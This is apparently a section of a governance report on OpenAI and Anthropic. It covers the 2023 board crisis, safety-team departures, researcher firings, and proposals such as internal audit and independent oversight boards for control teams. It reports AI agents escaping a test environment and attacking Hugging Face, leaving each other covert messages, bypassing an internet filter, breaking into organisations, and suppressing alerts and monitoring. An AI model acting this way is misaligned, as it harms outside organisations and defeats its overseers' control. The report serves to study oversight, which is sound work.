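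The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. At the trial, Toner attributed the firing to a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. A review could confirm or reject that without finding any dispute about the pace of AI. The new directors could vouch for how Altman treated them, but a chief executive who has just been fired for a lack of candour has a strong reason to be candid with the next board. Taylor, who chaired that board, had also been the staff's choice in their letter. None of this shows that the reply was wrong, but the reply doesn't settle what happened before the new directors arrived. The verdict in Musk's lawsuit doesn't settle it either, because the case concerned his claims about OpenAI's nonprofit mission. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 and that Musk said he would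 appeal.

Musk's lawyers were more interested in money as a motive. They asked Sutskever whether, on the Saturday after the firing, he had been worried about losing his shares, and he said he hadn't. His stake was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, so some scepticism is reasonable, but he had voted to fire Altman while he held it. For the rest of the staff, the best test would be whether people with more to gain from the share sale signed earlier. Nobody seems to have published data on this, and the final list of signatories is of little use because almost everyone is on it.

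Toner gave a more mixed explanation in her podcast interview. She said staff had been led to believe that the only choices were Altman's immediate return or the end of the company. Some wanted to protect the money they expected from the share sale, others loved their work and colleagues, and many were afraid of opposing Altman. Toner has an obvious interest in an account that doesn't depend on her board being wrong. But her description fits the coordination model well, since people with different motives would all sign once they believed the company would otherwise collapse.

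The structure may also never have been able to work. According to Fortune (2024), Toner and McCauley similarly argued that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself. Fan and Nguyen criticise the unusual structures of AI startups as full of conflicts and want the law to require a safety committee on the board. The nonprofit's directors had legal control of OpenAI, but much of its value lay in employees who could leave and in computing power that Microsoft supplied. If Microsoft was willing to hire the whole staff, the directors could be left with little to control.

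One crisis can't show that this was inevitable. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that scholars of coups often ignore the failed ones. The same bias applies here because a board that fires a chief executive without losing its staff rarely becomes famous. OpenAI's directors still kept Altman and Brockman off the new board, got an outside investigation and left D'Angelo in his seat. A board with no real power wouldn't have won those terms from people who were threatening to take nearly all the staff with them. A better-prepared board, with a chief executive ready to take over and defend the decision, might have won more, but Microsoft could still have made the same offer on Monday morning.

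## Safety teams under strain at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI broke up its best-known safety team in May 2024, six months after staff helped to bring Sam Altman back. The Superalignment team worked on keeping much more capable future models under human control. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left that month, and OpenAI spread the team's work across the company, as Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman and Greg Brockman replied that they didn't yet know when new models would reach OpenAI's safety bar, and that it was fine if this delayed releases.

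Leike was senior enough that he could presumably have met with the directors, but he was short of computing power, which a reporting line doesn't provide.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the same team, told the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in June 2024 that he had written a memo calling OpenAI's protection against theft by foreign governments badly inadequate, and had sent it to a couple of board members after a serious security incident. He said the personnel department then formally warned him for sharing it with the board. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking, over a planning document he had shown to outside researchers. He said he had removed anything sensitive from the document, and that the company told him the security memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI replied that the concerns he raised, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his dismissal,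 and that it disagreed with many of his claims.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the warning and the dismissal file. If Aschenbrenner is right, his second channel did inform the directors, and OpenAI punished him for using it. If OpenAI is right, he broke an unrelated rule after going to the board. Colleagues deciding whether to write to a director would have had trouble telling which had happened.

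### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times saw the messages, and DT Next carried its account as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. According to the two employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

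Their warning reached the company's leadership, which briefs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). It is unclear whether any director heard about the emails. Staff also told the Times that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman wasn't closely involved.

The employees had asked about safety and got an answer about the schedule. The two emails are easy to overrate in hindsight, because a company that tests models at this speed probably gets many worried messages, and reporters look for the ones that came before an accident. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

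OpenAI missed another sign for a different reason. As early as May, one of its teams noticed that agents working on unrelated tasks, in supposedly separate environments, were leaving each other messages on an improvised message board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's structure, says that nobody understood the significance at the time. The agents later crashed the service they had broken into, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board. Even a loyal team with a reporting line to the board of directors can't report a warning sign that it doesn't recognize.

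The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and involved more than 17,000 separate actions. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected it and shut it down on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. The control team therefore could not have reported the attack to the board until after Hugging Face had stopped it.

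California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of the escape for weeks and broke its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A court hasn't tested these allegations. Pusateri objected in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the state was singling out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

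The figure of 80 raises a practical difficulty for any board. Directors would have had little time for anything else if they had heard about every incident, but they wouldn't have known what was happening if they had heard about none. Somebody at OpenAI presumably chose which incidents were serious enough to pass on, but it isn't public who that was or whether the SSC had agreed on how to choose.

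### OpenAI's pauses and the two Astra models

After the attack, OpenAI paused internal work on its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra on 7 August wherever that work didn't meet new controls, Reuters reported. On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in the part of its training that prepares new models for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (2026).

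On 1 September OpenAI said that Astra had reached its highest danger level for cyberattacks, "Critical". Two days later it began releasing a version of the model that refuses advanced cyber requests. The SSC evidently let Astra through, but how closely it reviewed the model isn't public. By 11 September the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, hadn't commented publicly on the recent incidents, according to Sizov's *OpenAI Adds a Well-Known AI Campaigner to Its Board* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting. OpenAI hadn't answered TechCrunch's question about what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety.

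The next pause was much broader. On 20 September, by OpenAI's account, an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had also said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India named the chatbot incident as the trigger, while the Associated Press tied the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

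Paul Christiano joined the SSC on 9 September, between the release of Astra and the shelving of its successor. The timing doesn't show that he influenced the second decision, because the chatbot incident also fell between the two, regulators and senators had begun to investigate OpenAI, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have done worse in its tests. Any of these could have been reason enough to shelve the model, even if the committee had said nothing.

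### Anthropic's halted evaluations

Anthropic had similar trouble, disclosing on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. On 31 August it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It isn't clear whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) or the board's safety and risk committee learned about the break-ins before the public did.

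Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September with a public warning that AI might wipe out humanity. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so resigning cost him money. His resignation got far more attention than most internal memos do, but it also meant that Anthropic lost an employee who was worried about the danger.

In August, members of Congress led by Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had asked both companies for more information. Both replied, but his office said neither had been as open as he had asked (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). According to a later letter from his office, OpenAI had replied by citing a conference talk, a blog post and outside research on the attack.

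The table covers the main decisions of the summer at both companies.

| Event in 2026 | Who noticed the problem | Who decided what to do | When directors heard | When the public heard | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut it down | Unclear | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Whether directors knew of the staff's earlier warnings |
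| OpenAI agents' access to government sites and health databases | OpenAI and outsiders | Unclear | Unclear | By 25 September for the US sites | Who at OpenAI knew first |
| OpenAI's August pauses | OpenAI, after the attack | OpenAI, no person named | Unclear | 7 and 18 August | Who proposed them |
| Clearing of GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's testers | Company leadership, with the SSC able to stop it | Before launch, if OpenAI followed its rules | 1 September | Whether the SSC voted |
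| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | OpenAI, no person named | Unclear | By 25 September | Which incident prompted it |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's testers | OpenAI, no person named | Unclear | 28 September, through the press | Whether the SSC asked for it |
| Anthropic's halted evaluations | Unclear | Anthropic, no person named | Unclear | 30 July for the break-ins, 31 August for the halt | Whether the LTBT played any part |

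The column for directors is nearly empty, so the pauses are poor evidence about reporting lines. The announcement would have been the same whether a board ordered the pause, executives acted on their own after seeing the test results, or a company lawyer pointed out what a second Hugging Face incident would cost.

OpenAI and Anthropic choose their directors in different ways, yet both stopped similar work within weeks of each other. This suggests that something they had in common, probably public exposure, mattered more than the difference in their structures, but a comparison of two companies is too rough to establish that.

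The September pause is a little more encouraging about the control teams themselves. In May OpenAI's staff saw agents behaving strangely, but two months passed before anyone understood what they had seen. In September the company noticed an escape in one training run and within days had stopped far more than that run. On 29 October it added that when it replayed the Hugging Face attack, its new monitoring systems raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead. A replay is an easier test than a live attack, because the monitors' builders already know what happened. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI also reported in early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

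### The dispute over the Preparedness team

Meanwhile, OpenAI reorganised the staff who work on its worst risks. Its Preparedness team was responsible for judging whether a model could cause a catastrophe. The team had already lost one leader in July 2024, when OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry to work on AI reasoning, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. OpenAI said he would still do safety work in his new role.

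In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack, to streamline the company before a share listing. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), published by The Next Web, includes both accounts. The Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its story.

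Biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement each have their own leader, and all these leaders report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The two sides agree that this is the arrangement but dispute what to call it. Nobody seems to have lost their job. Constantin objects that no single team now has an overview of all the risks.

That could affect what the directors hear, because some dangers only show up when somebody puts two results together. Suppose the cyber staff find that a model can break out of a weak test environment, and the self-improvement staff find that it can hide its work from the monitors. Either result might look manageable alone, but together they mean the model could escape unnoticed. If each leader passes on a worrying result with a probability of 0.6, the invented figure used earlier for a crisis, Jain gets both results only 36% of the time (0.6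 × 0.6). A single team that already had both would need to send only one warning, which would reach her 60% of the time.

The new arrangement could also help, because a specialist who runs the biology work may notice things that a general manager would miss. If several leaders each knew a director, the board would also have several sources, but there is no public sign that they have such access. Jain seems to combine the information before it goes further up, so the directors' view of catastrophic risk may depend heavily on how she and the managers above her describe it.

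The Hugging Face attack complicates the case for both sides of the argument over the reorganisation. Different people saw different parts of the problem that spring and nobody put them together, which is what critics of the reorganisation fear. But the Preparedness team still existed in its old form at the time, and that didn't prevent the attack.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI started a leak inquiry within weeks. According to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff called in several employees, including the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal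 phones. The staff found that some of them had set their chats on the messaging app Signal to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

The chats were with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. OpenAI had let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the records. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He had argued inside the company that METR wouldn't get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from trade secrets.

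Balesni had another reason to talk to Greenblatt, as both had drafted proposals for AI companies to avoid designs that hide a model's "chain of thought", the written reasoning that lets people check what the model is doing. Balesni discussed his proposal with a senior executive and a board member. Wang worked on the company's safety cases and had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development. A petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees made the term popular.

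| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | Signal wasn't approved, but using it wasn't the sole reason |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He had permission to talk to Greenblatt and took out company secrets | The same |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | The access itself wasn't a problem |

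The reasons for the firings come from the researchers, since OpenAI hasn't published its findings on any of them. Korbak wrote, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that nobody gave him any details or put anything in writing. OpenAI's head of safety told him he was fired. If that was still Jain, the person who directs the work on catastrophic risks and receives its findings also told one of the safety staff that he had lost his job. One person would then hold several of the powers in a reporting line, though somebody else may have made the decision.

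### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the Mission Advisory Council, another body that they say oversees safety at OpenAI. They denied being the source of The Information's story. They also mentioned a rumour about a "shared board-level memo", which they said OpenAI had never raised with them. They asked the company to keep its promises to outside assessors, make sure its models can still be monitored, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

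OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the inquiry had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but they didn't say what the breach was. They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so.

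OpenAI and the fired researchers agree on several points. OpenAI investigated a leak and fired all three. At least two of them used Signal with Greenblatt, and nobody disputes that outside contact was part of Korbak's job. OpenAI also agrees with the letter that the whole industry needs to keep its models monitorable. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports Wang's remark that the leadership claimed to agree strongly with a letter from people it had just fired.

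The dispute is over whether the three researchers OpenAI fired passed on confidential information, and whether that was why it fired them. Balesni calls the stated grounds a pretext and says he never shared the company's intellectual property (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). He claims that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). Greenblatt also denies leaking anything to The Information.

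Some of the evidence favours OpenAI, which had tolerated loud criticism from these people. Balesni had written publicly, while working there, that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak had said that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad to be allowed to say so. Hundreds of their colleagues had signed the petition and kept their jobs, which suggests that speaking out was not enough by itself to get someone fired.

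On the other hand, the three had been central to the METR investigation, the effort to keep models monitorable and the campaign for pacing, which makes it suspicious that a leak inquiry would pick out just them. An innocent explanation is that leak investigators look for employees who talk to outsiders, and safety staff who work with outside assessors do so routinely. But those contacts would also give a manager who wanted to get rid of the three an easy excuse.

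Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, while people at OpenAI did not comment. They may have stayed silent because they were afraid, or because they knew something they couldn't repeat.

By this report's definition, the three could have been loyal or disloyal, depending on facts that only a few people know. Taking a proposal to a board member counts as telling the truth to an accountable body. Passing designs to an outsider against the company's rules would be a breach even if it made the world safer. Balesni could have taken a proposal to the director without passing designs to an outsider. OpenAI's statements don't suggest that it held his contact with the director against him, which makes his case different from the one Aschenbrenner describes.

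The dismissals affect the colleagues who stayed, whoever is right about them. Korbak says these colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but some of them probably do feel that way. In the earlier reporting condition, the dismissals raise L, the expected loss from speaking up. Vague rules make this worse, because a tester who can't tell which conversation got three people fired may avoid all such conversations, including those with a director. OpenAI could reduce this fear fairly easily by publishing the rules the letter asked for.

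The researchers worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to drop METR, but in November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors' access falls short of what Altman had promised.

### Silence from the committees

Management replied to the letter, but none of the three bodies it was addressed to seems to have answered in public. They may well have answered privately, and a company's lawyers would normally tell directors to say nothing about a dismissal. But the SSC is unusually well placed to deal with this dispute, because a director could read the whole file in confidence. OpenAI can't easily publish its evidence without revealing the secrets it is trying to protect, and the researchers can't rebut a charge that nobody has specified. A single public sentence confirming that the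 committee had read the file would be a start on the verifiable behaviour Christiano asked for.

In a letter of 29 October, described in Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), twenty House Democrats asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anybody else for raising safety concerns, and pointed out that the company hadn't mentioned the two employees who warned executives before the Hugging Face attack in its August reply to Congress. They wanted the pause on OpenAI's most capable models to continue until independent oversight was in place. They set a deadline of 13 November, but it isn't clear whether OpenAI met it.

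In 2026, people at both companies stopped training runs, tests and a planned release, which must have been very expensive. Many critics had expected less of them. The companies' announcements almost never show whether a reporting line to the board had anything to do with it, because they use "we" without identifying who made the decision.

California's lawsuit might eventually reveal more. It names both the company and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants, and the SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, so the state could ask for its records. Getting them into public view could take years, since the private messages from the fight over Altman took more than two years to come out in court. The complaint also quotes a line against OpenAI about the "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control. It attributes the line to current and former employees, but the wording matches what Christiano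 wrote when he joined the SSC.

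## Proposals to make the team independent of management

As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI's managers didn't need the board's consent in 2026 to reorganise the Preparedness team or to fire three safety researchers. Most proposals for protecting a control team would take some of these powers away from management, but they differ in which powers they move and who gets them. Some would leave a tester who owns a lot of shares about as likely to stay silent as before.

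### An independent agency inside the company

Caputo's model comes from American regulators such as the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates. A president who controlled the Fed could order it to overheat the economy before elections. To prevent this, its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can't remove them without cause, and the Fed funds itself with interest on government securities.

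Caputo would give similar protection to OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tested models, and to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which reviewed the team's findings. The board would have to ratify appointments to both groups, and members would be protected from removal. A reserved fund that didn't depend on the company's growth would pay for their work. If members thought a model was dangerous, they would report directly to the board, which would still make the decision, and the chief executive couldn't sack them for reporting.

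Caputo's complaint about OpenAI's rules in 2024 was partly that the chief executive chose the SAG's members and chair, after consulting the board. He also objected that membership rotated every year, which left little time to gain experience, and that the rules did not protect members from removal. The SAG decided which cases went to the company's leaders and the board. If the Preparedness team found a risk and the SAG disagreed, the SAG could recommend doing nothing.

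Little of this seems to have changed in OpenAI's published documents. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* describes the SAG as a group of "OpenAI leaders", and there is no public sign that directors vote on who joins it. In May 2026 the company added a second document explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code, but OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation. The SAG would be hard to make independent of management, whoever appoints it, because it is a group of leaders advising other leaders.

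The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would probably be the right body to ratify appointments. According to the OpenAI Foundation, it oversees safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. The Foundation's announcement also lists Paul Christiano as a member of the Foundation's board and a non-voting observer on the company's board. Zico Kolter is also a non-voting observer there, so if the company's board ratified appointments, two of the people best able to judge a safety tester would have no vote.

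Caputo's protections have gaps. They protect the team's members but not its work, so managers could still split the team up or give its job to someone else. Nobody seems to have lost their job in the reorganisation that Constantin described, so a rule against dismissal wouldn't have prevented it. To close this gap, the board would also need to approve changes to the team's duties. A researcher paid from the reserved fund who still owns a lot of company shares also has almost as much to lose from a cancelled launch as before.

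The agency model has also become weaker in American law. Lawfare reports that in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held that the president could fire a federal trade commissioner to advance his policies, despite a law limiting such removals. The decision is about the president's powers and doesn't stop a company from protecting its own staff. But it shows that somebody with more authority can override protection against removal. At a company, that could be the board that granted the protection.

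### Internal audit

The internal auditors Schuett proposes would report to the board, usually through its audit committee. The chief auditor would have the job protection that the profession's rules already provide. In Schuett's account, the chief auditor tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimate of how large a risk is.

The auditors might find that nobody had tested a model for some dangerous ability, or that the people who built it were explaining away a bad result. They could attend meetings and read documents to see whether the company was fulfilling the purpose of its safety framework or only its formal requirements. Staff who were afraid of their managers could also go to the auditors, who could raise those concerns with the board without secrets leaving the company.

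But auditors don't give orders to the people they audit. Suppose an auditor finds that the control team skipped an expensive test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. If the auditor told the team which test to run and how, the auditor would have to judge those same instructions in next year's audit. So the auditor reports the gap, and management or the board orders the test. This keeps the auditor's judgment separate from the work, but it also means that an audit can't stop a model, and if the directors ignore the report, it serves only as a good record of what went wrong.

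Schuett acknowledges limits to his proposal. He thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that added weeks or months to the six months OpenAI spent on safety work before releasing GPT-4. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. Few people know both auditing and advanced AI, so he suggests that companies train some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing. He also wants regulation eventually, because companies shouldn't evaluate themselves. The experiment in which auditors gave lower fraud ratings when they reported to the audit committee is another reason not to expect too much from the reporting line alone.

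### What AI auditors would check, and how often

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, work through the practical choices. They divide the possible subjects of an audit into three levels:

| Level | What auditors check | How fast the findings go out of date | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities and filters on harmful answers work | Quickly, as people find ways around safeguards | Theft of the model |
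| Systems | Who can use the model, how staff monitor it and how they respond to incidents | More slowly | How dangerous the model is |
| Governance | Who decides, who must hear about problems and who can override a safeguard | Slowest | Safeguards that exist only on paper |

An audit of governance would be cheap and would address the reporting line directly. An auditor could follow one alarming result from the tester's notes to the board's papers and record every change of wording on the way. But an audit of governance alone can give false reassurance. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, yet it left known weaknesses unrepaired and attackers used them.

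A company can staff the audit team with its own employees or hire an outside firm. Employees know the company and can work inside its security systems, but outsiders may doubt their independence. Employees who come from the safety team may also end up checking safeguards they helped design, unless they first spend time away from that work. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it needs access to the company's secrets and may hope to sell it other services. Gomez and colleagues favour employing a chief auditor who brings in outside specialists as needed. A company can also change its approach later, as the British bank Monzo did when it moved from fully outsourced audits in 2018 to mostly in-house ones by 2024.

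Auditors usually review high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so about three models could come out between audits. Quarterly audits would be more current but would take safety staff away from their work to answer auditors' questions. After an incident, auditors can do a quick, limited review in six to eight weeks, but the attack on Hugging Face was over in three days. Software that checks logs continuously would be faster, although it would also need to be audited. Audits are therefore best for finding a broken reporting line before a crisis and won't help much during one.

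Auditors are supposed to see everything they need, but AI developers have good reason to hesitate, because a company can't get a dangerous model back once a thief has copied its files. However, auditors who see only policies and procedures can't tell whether anybody follows them. They need interviews and incident records for that, and technical data to check the model itself. Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms, different levels of access and monitored, time-limited sessions. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has already worked this way at OpenAI, with limited access to the internal reasoning of two models.

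Some outside reviews are less thorough. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers about a detailed list of assumptions and mostly didn't inspect the sensitive evidence behind those answers. Reviewers can still catch bad reasoning this way, but they are much less likely to catch a manager who leaves something out. Auditors with this little access should therefore tell the board how limited their assurance is.

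### Apollo Research's two oversight bodies

Checks before a launch don't cover a model that a company uses only internally. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, propose two bodies to deal with this. (Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired, was a co-author.)

An Internal Deployment Team, made up of technical and governance staff, would test a model before anyone in the company used it for real work. The team would also set up restrictions on the model's use and write a report for an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. The board would decide whether the company could use the model, who could use it and for what, and could ask outside experts for help if it was unsure.

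The company would appoint independent outsiders to the overseeing board, or the board could consist of government officials once models became a serious concern for national security. The proposal has much less detail about who would hire, pay or dismiss the staff team. If those powers stayed with management, the board would base its decisions on a report by people whose careers management controlled.

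The proposal partly makes up for this by giving the board its own information. The board could review daily how staff use a model, audit who has access, and rely on automatic alerts or lockouts when someone breaks the rules. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this raises the chance that the board finds out for itself. If researchers had quietly given a model access to the whole company's code, a board member might see it in the usage data even if nobody dared to report it. But directors who meet occasionally can't check this data every day, so they would need a few staff of their own.

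Stix and colleagues acknowledge that an external board can fail, since its value depends on its authority and on who can disband or overrule it. They cite what happened to OpenAI's board in 2023. That board had far more legal power than an oversight board appointed by the company would have.

### A project that needs permission to continue

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) designed her proposal in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* for a different kind of organisation. She imagines that the US government has taken over the development of the most advanced AI and runs it as a single project, but takes no position on whether it should.

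A civilian-led board of technical experts would have authority from Congress to approve or block the project's main decisions. The project would need its approval at several points:

1. before the main training of a model begins
2. after that training and before further refinement
3. before anyone uses the model inside the project
4. before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

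Before each step, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the step is safe enough. Going ahead would take more than a simple majority of the board. A separate risk-monitoring team, which wouldn't manage the risks itself, would estimate the chance of catastrophe.

Under this proposal, a missing report means the board doesn't vote and the model doesn't advance. At most companies the launch goes ahead unless somebody stops it, so a softened report or a missed email favours the launch. Requiring evidence also makes it harder for directors to approve whatever management proposes, as an uninformed board tends to do in Aghion and Tirole's model. The Columbia investigators thought the shuttle's managers should have asked for the same kind of proof. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a convincing safety case may not be possible for very advanced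 models, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

She would also let any member of the technical staff stop a training run immediately. The employee would contact a designated colleague to carry out the pause. The colleague wouldn't interact with the model while on duty, in case the model had become good at manipulating people. Within an hour, the employee might have to justify the pause to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams. If the threat looked credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior government official within a few more hours. The board would have the final say on when to restart. Toyota has a similar rule in its factories, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to stop it.

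Someone could use false alarms to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a pause, but a review might take too long in a real emergency. She prefers to require senior approval for long pauses. If 200 people had the right to pause, each used it wrongly once every five years, and each false alarm stopped work for an hour, the project would lose about 40 hours a year, or less than 0.5% of its running time. Restarting a large training run could add to the loss from each pause, but the loss would still be small compared with many of the delays that companies already accept.

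Staff could raise slower-moving problems through a formal dissent channel modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A panel of three, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, would examine the complaint. The employee could complain anonymously through a representative, although in a team of four, managers may easily guess who it was. The employee could also appeal. This is better than a suggestion box because the panel has to try to resolve the disagreement.

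The president could order a halt to the project without asking anyone, which is useful when another country threatens war over it. But the project's main weakness is that a president who wanted to press ahead might try to replace a cautious board. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress may find it hard to prevent that, because the board's members would be exercising government power. A private company could protect its directors more easily.

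### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Sam Altman spoke of giving them "employee level" access. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, whose work ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes:

| Organisation | Its work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
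| Apollo Research | Checks whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| Goodfire | Studies models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Assesses alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Transluce | Looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |

The evaluators embedded at OpenAI work for other organisations, so OpenAI's managers don't write their performance reviews or decide their promotions. Depending on the job, they can get access to unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI still chose them and agreed what each one would examine. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the protocols for these assessments cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

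Other safety researchers are disappointed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access is very narrow, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of the NPR report, adds, citing Apollo, that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches the evaluators, they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation.

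That rule removes most of the benefit for a tester with a complaint about her manager. She would have to identify herself to the company to reach someone outside her chain of command, only weeks after OpenAI fired three people in a dispute over outside contacts. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for confirming things they learn informally. It added that nobody has set standards for this kind of work yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators. A cautious start is understandable when outsiders can see unreleased models, but they still see much less than an employee can.

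If an evaluator such as METR could take an alarming result straight to the SSC, the directors would have a second channel that bypasses management. The directors might otherwise learn about the problem at about the same time as the public, if a dispute over the result stayed with management until publication.

### Legal protection for staff who report

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, protects covered employees who report a danger to the authorities or to a manager with the power to deal with it. The company must give anyone who uses its anonymous channel a monthly update on the investigation. Officers and directors receive quarterly updates, but if a complaint is about one of them, the company can leave it out of that person's update. The law doesn't change who hires, directs or pays a control team.

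An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule is fairly generous to employees, who rarely have access to managers' private messages. A court can also award legal fees to an employee who wins. But the case may take years, and in the meantime the employee needs another job, quite possibly in the same small industry.

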